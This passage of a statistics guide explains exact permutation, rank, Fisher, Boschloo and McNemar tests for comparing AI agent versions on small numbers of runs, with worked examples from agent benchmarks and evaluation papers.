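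*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact if all the random arrangements differ from one another and from the real one. Programs usually allow repeats, which makes the p-value slightly too high. The effect is negligible when there are 138 billion splits to draw from. With eight runs, the developer can list all 70 splits.

A p-value from random splits also varies with the splits drawn. With 9,999 splits and a true p-value of 0.05, the estimate will usually fall between 0.046 and 0.054. The developer should fix the random seed in advance, to avoid being tempted to rerun the test with new splits when the result is 0.051.

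### Ties

Coarse scores produce many ties. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on setting up software so that it runs reliably, and its Deployment Score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. With forty runs, almost every run will share its score with several others.

The usual solution is to give tied runs the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose an old version scores 1, 1, 2 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and a new version scores 2, 3, 3 and 3. The two runs that scored 1 occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The three runs that scored 2 each get 4, and the three that scored 3 each get 7. The old version's rank sum is 1.5 + 1.5 + 4 + 4 = 11, so U is 1. Counting pairs gives the same U, because the old version wins none and ties two, and each tie counts as half a win.

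The permutation test works as before, but the developer must count the relabellings of these particular ranks. Three of the 70 have a rank sum of 11 or lower, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.043. A printed table for data without ties would give 0.029 for the same U. The critical values of 127 and 138 also assume no ties, so they are only a rough guide when the scores are coarse. The tally method for average scores also works for tied ranks if the ranks are first doubled to turn any halves into whole numbers.

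Many statistics packages switch to a normal approximation when scores are tied, often without making this obvious. The switch changes the p-value most when there are only two possible scores. For the earlier example of 9 successes against 15, the Mann–Whitney test with the usual normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.058, compared with the exact 0.105. A developer with coarse scores should request an exact or permutation p-value and check that the software provides one. Breaking ties by adding small random numbers to the scores is a poor alternative because the result then depends partly on those numbers.

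### Means, ranks or medians

Suppose the new version's slowest run gets stuck in a loop and takes 90 minutes instead of 9. The new version's average rises from 5.75 to 26 minutes, so it now looks much slower than the old version, which averages 9.25. Its rank sum rises only from 12 to 14, because the 90-minute run counts only as the slowest of the eight. By rank, the new version still looks faster, with a one-sided p-value of 0.17. The medians stay at 5.5 minutes for the new version and 9 for the old one.

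All of these answers are valid. A team that pays for computing by the minute should look at the average, because it has to pay for all 90 minutes. The ranks are more useful to a user who wants to know which version will probably finish first.

| Statistic | What it compares | Effect of one extreme run | Runs per arm to match a t-test on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average score or total cost | Can decide the result | 20 |
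| Rank sum or U | How often one version beats the other | Limited, whatever the run's size | 21 |
| Difference in medians | The middle of each arm | Usually very small | 31 |

The figures in the last column come from large-sample theory and assume that scores are normally distributed and that the change shifts every score by the same amount. Under those conditions, the rank test needs about one more run per arm than the t-test. For other continuous distributions, it never needs more than about 23 runs to match the t-test's 20. It can need far fewer when extreme scores are common. For the double exponential, a standard long-tailed distribution, 13 or 14 are enough. Ranks are therefore a good default when the developer expects a general shift in the scores and isn't specifically interested in the average.

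The rank test is a bad choice if the change mainly affects rare, serious failures. The earlier agent scores 95 except in the 5% of runs that fail early. If a new version never fails, the average rises from 90.5 to 95, but the new version's chance of winning a pairing, with ties counted as half, is only 52.5%. A test on averages measures the right quantity here, but it can still miss the improvement because twenty runs of the earlier agent will often contain no failures.

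Extreme runs also weaken a permutation test on averages. If one run costs far more than the other 39 together, the gap between the averages depends mainly on which arm contains that run. Half of the relabellings put it in the "new" arm and half in the "old" arm, so the test can hardly detect a moderate difference between the arms in the remaining runs.

Ranks can also give circular results when there are more than two versions. Suppose version A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, version B scores 1, 6 or 8, and version C scores 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. All three average 5. A team ranking several versions therefore needs a score for each version, such as its average, rather than pairwise wins alone.

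### Unequal spreads

The main objection to permutation tests is that their null hypothesis is that the two versions have identical distributions of scores, while developers usually want to know only whether the averages are equal. Two versions can have the same average but different spreads, and a small p-value may then reflect the difference in spread.

The problem is worst when the arms differ in size. Suppose the new version has 10 runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the old one has 40 runs with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages are equal. The variance of the gap between the sample averages is 9/10 + 1/40 = 0.925. Shuffling mixes the runs, so the scores in each shuffled arm have a variance of about (10 × 9 + 40 × 1)/50 = 2.6. The gap between the shuffled averages then has a variance of 2.6/10 + 2.6/40 = 0.325. Because the shuffled gaps vary too little, the real gap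 looks more unusual than it is. By the normal approximation, a two-sided test at the 5% level would give a false positive about a quarter of the time. If the smaller arm had the smaller spread instead, the rate would be about 0.1%, and the test would miss many real differences.

*Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows that when the test compares averages, its false-positive rate approaches the intended level in large samples if the arms are equal in size or have equal variances. With twenty runs in each arm of the example above, both variances are 0.5. This is a good reason to keep the arms equal in size. For medians, however, the test is generally invalid even with large, equal arms unless the two distributions are the same.

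Equal arms do not fully protect the rank test either. Suppose the old version takes 30 minutes, give or take a few seconds, while the new version's times are spread evenly between 10 and 50 minutes. Each version is equally likely to be faster. With twenty runs per arm, each new run that takes more than 30 minutes is slower than practically all twenty old runs, so U is 20 times the number of such runs. The two-sided test detects a difference if that number is at most 6 or at least 14, which happens in 11.5% of experiments, more than twice the intended rate.

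#### The studentised test

The standard remedy is to divide the gap by an estimate of its standard error, which statisticians call studentising. For averages, the statistic becomes

S = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s²ₓ/n₁ + s²ᵧ/n₂),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two arms, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. This is the statistic from Welch's t-test. The difference is in the p-value, because the developer recalculates S for every relabelling and does not compare it with a t-distribution.

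*Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) lists earlier uses of this idea by Neuhaus in 1993 and Janssen from 1997 onwards. Janssen proved that it works for averages when the arms differ in both size and variance, and Chung and Romano extended the result to a wide class of statistics, including medians. As the arms grow, the distribution of S across the relabellings approaches a standard normal. If the averages are equal, so does its distribution across repeated experiments, whatever the spreads are, and the false-positive rate therefore approaches the intended level. If the two distributions are identical, the test is still exact at any sample size, because exactness doesn't depend on the choice of statistic. In simulations reported in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the studentised test's rejection rate stayed approximately correct when the ordinary test's was unreliable.

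With twenty runs in each arm, however, studentising does not change the p-value for a comparison of averages. Relabelling does not alter the total variation among the forty scores, so when the arms are equal in size, a larger gap between the averages leaves less variation inside the arms and gives a larger S. Both statistics therefore put the relabellings in the same order. Studentising is worth the small extra effort if one arm ends up with more runs than the other. It can also change the result for ranks, and in 2007 Neubert and Brunner developed a rank version that allows ties.

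More seriously, the remedy is exact only if the runs are exchangeable. Otherwise its guarantee applies only to large samples, and twenty runs can be too few. For example, the same erratic agent, whose true average is 90.5, could be compared with a steady agent that has the same average but always scores between 90 and 91. In 36% of experiments, none of the erratic agent's twenty runs fails. All its scores are then higher than all of the steady agent's, and the p-value is about 0.00000000001, with or without studentising. The same would happen if the steady agent averaged 92, and the tiny p-value would then favour the agent with the lower average.

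The result is still valid evidence that the two versions behave differently, since one is erratic and the other is not. If the runs were randomised, a small p-value supports the claim that the change affected the scores. To claim that the change raised the average, the developer also has to consider whether the sample missed rare failures, which no calculation can recover. Plotting all forty scores will show a difference in spread.

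### Paired runs

For paired runs, the developer can use a sign-flip test, the exact test that Nguyen applied to the 231 coding tasks. It lists every combination of plus and minus signs for the differences within pairs and counts those with a total at least as extreme as the observed total.

Suppose that in six pairs, the new version's score minus the old one's is +8, +5, +12, −2, +6 and +3, for a total of 32. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, only the observed one and the one with all six positive give a total of 32 or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, and the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. With twenty pairs there are about a million combinations, which a computer can list almost immediately.

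The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does the same with ranks. The developer ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here the only negative difference is also the smallest, so the sum is 1. Two of the 64 combinations of signs give a sum of 1 or lower, so the p-value is again 0.031. The sign test uses only the signs. Five of the six differences are positive, which gives a one-sided p-value of 7/64, or 0.109. This p-value is higher because the sign test ignores how small the one loss was.

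For twenty pairs without ties, the ranks add up to 210. A two-sided signed-rank test is significant at the 5% level if the smaller of the positive and negative rank sums is at most 52. A one-sided test is significant at that level if the rank sum for differences against the predicted direction is at most 60.

Many pairs will have a difference of zero, because both versions fail a hard task or get full marks on an easy one. Zeros do not affect the sign-flip test, since changing the sign of zero does nothing. In the signed-rank test, the developer can drop the zeros before ranking, as Wilcoxon recommended, or rank them and leave their ranks out of the sums. The two methods can give different p-values, so the plan should specify one. Ties and zeros make software more likely to switch to a normal approximation.

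Pairing does not remove the problem with unequal spreads. The sign-flip test requires the differences to be symmetric around zero, which randomised pairs guarantee if the change has no effect at all. If the change makes most runs slightly better and a few much worse, the test could indicate an improvement even when the true average difference is zero.

### Several tasks

A stratified permutation test relabels runs only within each task, as in the earlier four-task example. This keeps differences in task difficulty from hiding the effect of the change.

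| Task | Old version's scores | New version's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 18, 20, 23 | 24, 25, 27 |
| Easy | 85, 88, 89 | 90, 93, 94 |

The new version wins every comparison within a task. Each task allows 20 relabellings, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. The actual labelling is the most favourable to the new version, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/400, or 0.0025. If the developer ignored the tasks and ranked all twelve runs together, the old version's runs on the easy task would outrank the new version's runs on the hard task, and the p-value would be 83/924, or 0.090.

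A stratified test can use average scores or ranks. With ranks, the developer ranks the runs within each task and adds up the results. Ranking helps when the tasks have different scales, such as minutes on one and hours on another, because a few long tasks would otherwise dominate the total.

For a claim about new tasks, the developer should instead flip the sign of one difference per task. If some tasks are related, the developer should flip the signs of their differences together.

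Ding and colleagues used this approach to compare seven language models on 136 tasks from 14 families, with one run per model on each task. For each pair of models, they gave a task the value 1 if only the first model solved it, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both or neither did. They flipped the signs of all values in a family together, since tasks in the same family have a similar structure. With 14 families, there are 2^14, or 16,384, possible sign assignments.

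| Comparison | Tasks solved | Sign patterns at least as extreme | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 102 and 72 | 24 | 0.0015 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5 | 102 and 99 | 9,728 | 0.59 |

The original procedure was to draw 20,000 random patterns. There are fewer than 20,000 patterns in total, so listing them all was exact and took less work.

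The result depends on the model labels being exchangeable within each family. Some runs took place on a laptop and others on a server, and Ding and colleagues did not fully record which runs used which machine. A difference between the machines could therefore be mistaken for a difference between the models. The families also range from three to 18 tasks, so a few large ones can have most of the influence on the total.

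### Simulated false-positive rates and power

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. To select its defaults, Arawjo simulated paired comparisons with many shapes of data, including skewed scores, scores with many zeros, and five-point ratings that cluster at both ends of the scale. Each setting had 300 experiments with no real difference between the versions, and further experiments with differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. The false-positive rates below are for 20 pairs at the 5% level. Power is an average over sample sizes up to 100 and both effect sizes, so it is useful only for comparing the tests with one another.

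| Test | False positives, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores | False positives, five-point scores | Power, five-point scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (sign-flip) | 5.0% | 54.1% | 2.2% | 43.2% |
| Signed-rank | 4.8% | 53.7% | 4.5% | 47.2% |
| Sign test | 2.8% | 43.9% | 1.9% | 40.8% |
| Paired t-test | 4.9% | 54.2% | 4.9% | 49.2% |
| Basic bootstrap | 7.0% | 58.1% | 5.6% | 51.5% |

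For continuous scores, the permutation, signed-rank and t-tests have almost the same power, so using an exact test sacrifices very little. The sign test loses about ten percentage points of power because it ignores the sizes of the differences. The bootstrap appears to have the highest power, but only because it finds differences too easily, even when none exist.

On five-point scores, the exact permutation test loses power because many sign patterns give the same total, and the test has to count every pattern whose total equals the observed one. Its false-positive rate is only 2.2%, well under the 5% limit, and its power is six percentage points lower than the t-test's. The signed-rank test does better than the permutation test here, but probably because the software used an approximation. Results for success-or-failure data suggest this. An exact signed-rank test on such data is mathematically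 the same as the sign test, yet Arawjo reports false-positive rates of 1.9% for the signed-rank test and 0.3% for the sign test with 20 pairs.

With continuous scores, the highest false-positive rate in any single setting was 9.3% for the permutation test and 9.7% for the signed-rank and t-tests. Each rate was estimated from only 300 experiments, so across hundreds of settings, chance alone would produce a few rates near 9% even if the true rate were 5% everywhere.

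Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for scores and the sign test as a more cautious alternative, and evalstats does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items. The signed-rank test is a reasonable default for twenty pairs, but the simulations tested all of these methods under favorable conditions. When there was no real difference, both versions had the same distribution of scores, so the differences between them were symmetrical even if the scores were heavily skewed. For real benchmark data, Arawjo simulated the null hypothesis by randomly swapping the two scores for each item, which guarantees exchangeability. The false-positive rates therefore do not cover versions with equal averages but different spreads. They also cover only paired data, so they give no direct evidence about two separate arms of twenty.

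#### Scores from a language model

An exact test takes the scores as given, including any bias from a language model that grades the runs. A grader biased towards long answers will give higher scores to a version of the agent that writes more, even if its work is no better. The permutation test will correctly detect a difference in scores, which the developer may mistake for a difference in quality.

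A judge that usually agrees with people can still produce false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk was highest for most measures when agreement between the judge and human graders was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small consistent bias stands out.

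To correct the test for the judge's bias, evalstats estimates that bias from a random sample of items graded by people. Its main comparison function requires at least 50 items for this, more than twenty pairs of runs can provide. With only forty runs, it is usually simplest to have people grade all of them without knowing which version produced each one.

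## Testing success counts: Fisher, Boschloo and paired tests

Many benchmarks grade a run only as a success or a failure. A permutation test works on such results too, and its p-value can be computed with a short formula instead of by listing relabellings. This version is called Fisher's exact test. It is the best-known test for small samples of successes and failures, but it misses more real differences than it has to in order to stay within its false-positive limit. Statisticians have argued about how to fix this since the 1940s.

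### Fisher's exact test

Suppose an old version succeeds in 8 of 20 runs and a new one in 15 of 20, which makes 23 successes in total. If the two versions are equally good, every run has the same unknown chance of success, θ. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The probability that the new version has x successes and the old one has 23 − x is

C(20, x) · C(20, 23 − x) · θ²³ · (1 − θ)¹⁷.

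The probability of 23 successes in forty runs, however they fall, is C(40, 23) · θ²³ · (1 − θ)¹⁷. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of x successes for the new version, given the total:

P(x) = C(20, x) · C(20, 23 − x) / C(40, 23).

The success rate cancels out, so the developer doesn't need to know it. The resulting distribution is hypergeometric, and the one-sided p-value is the sum of its probabilities for x ≥ 15.

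| Successes, new version | Successes, old version | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 0.02201 |
| 16 | 7 | 0.00423 |
| 17 | 6 | 0.00050 |
| 18 or more | 5 or fewer | 0.00003 |
| Total | | 0.0268 |

Dealing cards gives the same answer. With 23 success cards and 17 failure cards, C(23, x) · C(17, 20 − x) of the C(40, 20) possible deals put x successes in the new version's pile, and that fraction equals P(x). The permutation test gives the same result whether it compares averages, ranks or success counts, because once the total is fixed, all three rise with x and put the deals in the same order. Fisher's test is therefore the permutation test for data that consist of zeros and ones.

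The one-sided p-value is 0.027 and the two-sided p-value is 0.054. At the 5% level, the improvement is significant only if the developer planned in advance to run a one-sided test of whether the new version is better.

### When one arm never fails

Success counts are whole numbers, so their p-values can take only certain values. Suppose one version succeeds in all twenty of its runs and the other fails in four of its twenty. If the versions are equally good, the chance that all four failures fall in one specified version is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37, or 0.053.

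| Failures in the other arm | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

At the 5% level, the result is significant with five failures but not with four, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Choosing the one-sided test here therefore gives a developer no advantage, and it rules out any claim in the other direction.

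### Two ways to form a two-sided p-value

The simplest way to get a two-sided p-value from Fisher's test is to double the smaller one-sided p-value. The other is to add up the probabilities of all tables (ways to split the total successes between the arms) that are no more likely than the observed one. The two methods agree when the arms are equal in size, because the hypergeometric distribution is then symmetric.

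They can disagree when the arms differ in size. Suppose a team compares 20 stored runs of the old version with 10 runs of the new one, and the new version fails three times while the old one never fails. The four possible tables have these probabilities:

| Failures, new version (10 runs) | Failures, old version (20 runs) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.468 |
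| 0 | 3 | 0.281 |

Doubling gives a p-value of 0.059. The second method gives 0.030, because no other table is as unlikely as the observed one. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only with the second method.

Doubling is the better default because it limits the false-positive rate to 2.5% in each direction, which is what most people expect from a two-sided 5% test. Not all software doubles by default. The Python library SciPy doubles for Boschloo's test but not for Fisher's. For R, R Documentation's *Boschloo's test for 2x2 Tables* lists both methods as options, called "central" (doubling) and "minlike". According to notes on R-universe about the same package, its default for Boschloo's test, "central", is not the traditional choice. With unequal arms, a developer should name the method in the plan and check that the software uses it.

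### Why Fisher's test is conservative

For each total number of successes, only a few p-values are possible, and usually none of them is close to 5%. With twenty runs per arm and a one-sided 5% test, the narrowest significant splits for some middling totals are:

| Total successes | Narrowest significant split | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 and 6 | 0.013 |
| 21 | 14 and 7 | 0.028 |
| 22 | 15 and 7 | 0.012 |
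| 23 | 15 and 8 | 0.027 |
| 24 | 16 and 8 | 0.011 |

Among experiments with these totals, the false-positive rate is between 1.1 and 2.8%, although the developer was willing to accept 5%. With four or fewer failures in total, it is zero because no split of the failures between the two versions can be significant. Averaged over all possible totals, the rate is 2.1% if both versions truly succeed half the time, 0.8% if both succeed 90% of the time, and 0.1% if both succeed 95% of the time. Keeping the rate this far below 5% reduces the test's power, and the gap is largest for agents that rarely fail.

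### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

In 1945, George Barnard proposed a way to use more of the allowance. The developer fixes the number of runs in each arm but not the total number of successes, so Barnard considered every table that the experiment could have produced. With twenty runs per arm, there are 21 × 21 = 441 possible tables.

The unknown success rate no longer cancels, so the test considers every success rate the two arms could share, from 0 to 100%. For each rate, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and the largest of these probabilities is the p-value. Statisticians call such tests unconditional because they do not condition on the total number of successes. They are exact if the runs are independent and all runs in an arm have the same chance of success.

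An unconditional test also needs a rule for deciding which tables are more extreme than others. In 1970 R. D. Boschloo proposed ranking them by Fisher's p-value. For 15 successes against 8, the one-sided test works as follows:

1. Calculate Fisher's one-sided p-value for the observed table, which is 0.0268.
2. Go through the 441 tables and keep those whose one-sided Fisher p-value is 0.0268 or lower.
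3. Choose a common success rate and add up the probabilities of the tables kept, using the binomial distribution for each arm.
4. Repeat the third step for other success rates and take the largest sum.

| Common success rate | Probability of the tables kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.38% |
| 60% | 1.48% |
| 70% | 1.31% |
| 80% | 1.13% |
| 90% | 0.59% |

Rates below 50% mirror those above it, so the worst cases are near 60% and 40%. Boschloo's p-value is about 0.015 one-sided and 0.030 two-sided, compared with 0.027 and 0.054 for Fisher's test. A developer who had planned a two-sided test would therefore report a difference with Boschloo's test but not with Fisher's. Readers can check the result in one line of code with SciPy's `boschloo_exact` function.

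Boschloo's p-value can never be higher than Fisher's. For any given total number of successes, the tables with a Fisher p-value of 0.0268 or less have a combined probability of at most 0.0268, by the definition of Fisher's p-value. Boschloo's p-value is an average of these combined probabilities over the possible totals, so it can't exceed 0.0268 either.

Boschloo originally described his test as Fisher's test with a higher threshold. For twenty runs per arm, checking all 441 possible tables shows that a 5% test can treat Fisher p-values up to 0.078 as significant if it is one-sided, and up to 0.092 if it is two-sided. These thresholds apply only to arms of twenty.

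### The dispute over the total

Boschloo's test gains power by averaging over failure totals that did not occur, and Fisher's supporters object to this. If one version never fails and the other fails four times, Boschloo's one-sided p-value is 0.030. Fisher's supporters think the relevant figure is 5.3%, the chance that all four failures land in that second arm when the runs are randomly divided between the two. They argue that the total carries almost no information about which version is better and only determines how informative the experiment can be. Four failures provide little information, and in their view the fact that the total could have been different does not add any.

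Barnard's supporters reply that the total number of successes was never fixed. A false-positive rate describes what happens when an experiment is repeated, and repetitions would produce different totals. If the runs are independent, a developer who always uses Boschloo's test at the 5% level will get false positives at most 5% of the time, and will detect more real improvements than they would with Fisher's test.

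For agent runs, the choice between Fisher's and Boschloo's tests also depends on which assumption is safer. Suppose a developer runs two equally good versions in random order, and the account's credit runs out after 29 of the 40 runs. The first 29 runs succeed and the last 11 fail, regardless of version. The random order gives a version chosen in advance eight or more of the 11 failures 7.8% of the time. For failure counts of 3 and 8, Fisher's one-sided p-value is also 0.078, so at the 5% level the developer correctly reports no difference. Boschloo's is about 0.043, so a developer using it would report a difference that does not exist. Its binomial calculation assumes that failures are independent, but these had a single cause.

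Fisher's test is therefore the safer choice when the developer has randomised the runs but suspects that they share causes, such as outages or changes at the provider, because randomisation alone justifies the test. Boschloo's test is preferable when each run has a fresh environment and nothing links one run to the next. The developer should choose between them before seeing the results, since taking the lower of the two p-values always means using Boschloo's test.

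### The mid-p correction

A simpler way to make Fisher's test less conservative is to use the mid-p value, which is the one-sided p-value minus half the probability of the observed table. For 15 successes against 8, it is 0.0268 − 0.0110 = 0.0158.

| Successes out of 20 | Fisher, one- and two-sided | Mid-p, one- and two-sided | Boschloo, one- and two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 8 | 0.027 and 0.054 | 0.016 and 0.032 | 0.015 and 0.030 |
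| 15 and 9 | 0.053 and 0.105 | 0.032 and 0.064 | 0.030 and 0.061 |
| 20 and 16 | 0.053 and 0.106 | 0.027 and 0.053 | 0.030 and 0.061 |

The mid-p test is not strictly exact, because its false-positive rate can exceed the limit. With three runs per arm and a one-sided limit of 10%, it detects an improvement when the new and old versions have 2 and 0 successes, 3 and 0, or 3 and 1. If both true success rates are 50%, the probability of getting one of these results, and so the false-positive rate, is 7/64, or 10.9%.

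Larger arms usually reduce or remove the excess. With twenty runs per arm, the mid-p test and Boschloo's test give significant results for exactly the same tables, in both one-sided and two-sided tests at the 5% level. In those two cases the mid-p test has the same guarantee as Boschloo's, provided the runs are independent, and a developer can calculate the mid-p value in a spreadsheet. The two tests may no longer agree if a crash leaves one arm with 18 runs.

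### Searching for the most powerful test

Boschloo's ranking is one of many possible rules. In *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2026) used a computer to search for the best one. A test specifies which tables to call significant. Twenty runs per arm give 441 possible tables, and therefore 2⁴⁴¹ possible tests. Baas and colleagues treat the choice as a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The items are tables, the weight is the worst-case false-positive rate, and the value is power averaged equally over all pairs of true success rates in which the new version is better. If the test calls one table significant, it must do the same for every table that favours the new version more strongly.

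They compared their knapsack test with Fisher's test and two other exact tests, all one-sided at 2.5%. One of those two ranks the tables by mid-p value, and the other by the usual z statistic for two proportions. Both use a method by Berger and Boos that takes the largest p-value only over a confidence interval for the common success rate, then adds a small amount (here 0.0005) in case the interval misses the true rate.

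| Runs per arm | True success rates | Fisher | Exact mid-p | Exact z | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% and 51% | 60.3% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| 25 | 1% and 27% | 65.7% | 77.0% | 84.1% | 80.4% |
| 25 | 20% and 58% | 74.0% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| 50 | 30% and 58% | 77.0% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| 150 | 30% and 46% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.8% |

Baas and colleagues chose these success rates so that the knapsack test would have at least 80% power, which makes Fisher's test look worse than it would at randomly chosen rates. Averaged over a grid of success rates, the knapsack test's power was higher than Fisher's by 9.8 percentage points with 10 runs per arm, 4.7 with 25, 3.1 with 50 and 1.1 with 150. The largest gap was 35 points, in a design with 4 runs in one arm and 16 in the other.

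Most of the gain in power comes from replacing Fisher's test, and the knapsack search adds little. With 10 runs per arm, all three alternatives had the same power. With 25, the knapsack test's power was on average 1.1 points higher than the exact mid-p test's and 0.5 points higher than the exact z test's. Since 20 runs per arm falls between these two designs, a developer using that many should expect any good unconditional test to gain five to ten points over Fisher's test. But Baas and colleagues note from earlier work that an unconditional test with a bad rule for ranking tables can do worse than Fisher's test.

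The choice of test can change whether a result is significant. In one clinical trial, 131 of 132 patients in one group had no rash, compared with 140 of 148 in the other. Fisher's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0271, which is above a 2.5% threshold. The exact mid-p, exact z and knapsack tests gave 0.0144, 0.0136 and 0.0130, which are all below it.

The knapsack test took up to about two hours to compute for 300 participants, although the result can be reused for any experiment of the same size. The test may depend on the settings of the optimisation software, and its p-values are optimal at only one significance level. Baas and colleagues offer a free web application for it, and the approach extends to tests with a margin. They recommend abandoning Fisher's test for most small samples, except for inference based on randomisation, which covers agent runs in a randomised order.

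### Paired successes and failures

If the developer runs both versions on each task as a pair, Fisher's test is no longer appropriate, because it ignores which runs belong together. The usual replacement is the exact McNemar test, which is another name for the sign test on decisive pairs. With m decisive pairs, of which the new version wins b, the one-sided p-value is the chance of b or more heads in m coin tosses:

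p = [C(m, b) + C(m, b + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ.

Doubling the one-sided p-value gives the two-sided p-value. If the new version succeeds in 15 of twenty pairs and the old one in 8, the result depends on how many pairs both versions succeed in.

| Both succeed | Only new succeeds | Only old succeeds | Neither succeeds | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.039 |
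| 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0.118 |

In the first row, the new version solves every task the old one solves and seven more, which is much stronger evidence than the totals alone. The third row shows what the developer should expect on average if the two results in a pair are unrelated. In that case, pairing gives a slightly higher p-value than the 0.054 from Fisher's test on separate arms. Pairing therefore helps mainly when tasks vary in difficulty.

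Many packages instead compute McNemar's test with a normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are few decisive pairs. For 9 wins and 2 losses, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.035 and the exact test gives 0.065. The mid-p correction is another option and gives 0.039.

Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, used the exact test to test whether agents that make several attempts at a question do better when later attempts are given a written reflection on earlier ones. They compared agents with and without reflections on 51 database questions and on 69 questions about a large knowledge graph, using two search methods on each set. One was a tree search, in which a second model scores each step and steers the agent towards promising paths. The other made five complete attempts and counted the question as solved if any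 succeeded.

| Questions | Search method | Solved only with reflections | Solved only without | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Tree search | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Database | Five attempts | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Knowledge graph | Tree search | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Knowledge graph | Five attempts | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |

Li and Tao conclude that the effect of reflections on accuracy depends on the search method, since it reached significance only with tree search. These p-values only weakly support that, because a significant result for one method and a non-significant one for the other do not show that the methods differ. That requires a direct comparison. For the database questions, Fisher's test can compare 6 wins and no losses with 5 wins and 2 losses. The chance that both losses would fall in the second group is 21/78, for a one-sided p-value of 0.27. For the knowledge graph, the same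 comparison gives 0.18. Both checks are rough, because the two search methods worked on the same questions.

The number of tests is also a problem. Li and Tao compared different kinds of memory with a no-memory baseline 19 times and judged significance by uncorrected p-values. Their strongest result was on the knowledge graph, where showing the agent the other options it had just tried let it answer 17 questions that the baseline missed, while it missed 3 that the baseline answered (p = 0.0026). Holm's method raises this p-value to 0.049 and puts all the others far above 0.05.

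### A published comparison of ten runs each

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

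The 20 runs include 9 successes. Of the C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to place them, 31,060 give Mythos Preview six or more, so Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.18 and the two-sided one is 0.37. Boschloo's test, which is less conservative, gives 0.13 one-sided and 0.26 two-sided. A gap this large often arises by chance between equally capable models, so these counts don't show that Mythos Preview is better at this attack. AISI presents the counts without claiming that one model is better on this task.

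If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, another would need to succeed in 9 of 10 for a significant two-sided result with Fisher's test, since 8 successes give a p-value of 0.070. With 20 runs per model, 12 successes against 6 would give a p-value of 0.055 one-sided and 0.11 two-sided.

The success counts also don't distinguish a run that stopped at step 30 of 32 from one that stopped at step 5. AISI recorded how many steps each run completed, so a rank test on those numbers could detect a difference in progress. That would not establish a difference in success rate, however, because a model can get further on average without completing the attack more often.

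## What twenty runs per arm can detect

Before starting the runs, a developer can calculate how likely the planned test is to detect a difference of a given size. The calculation needs the number of runs, the test, and an assumed true success rate for each version. It has two steps:

1. List every outcome that the test would call significant.
2. Add up the probabilities of those outcomes under the assumed success rates.

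### An old version that never fails

Suppose the old version never fails. Fisher's test is then significant at the 5% level only if the new version fails at least five of its twenty runs, so the power is the probability of five or more failures. If the new version's true failure rate is 20%, the probability of exactly k failures is C(20, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ. For zero to four failures this gives 1.2%, 5.8%, 13.7%, 20.5% and 21.8%. These add up to 63%, so the power is 37%.

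| True failure rate, new version | Power if five failures are needed | Power if four are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 58.9% |
| 25% | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| 30% | 76.2% | 89.3% |
| 35% | 88.2% | 95.6% |

The last column applies to a one-sided Boschloo's test, which needs only four failures. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. A test that needs five failures reaches 80% power only if the new version fails at least about 31% of the time. If the new version fails 10% of the time, that test will miss the problem in about 24 of 25 experiments.

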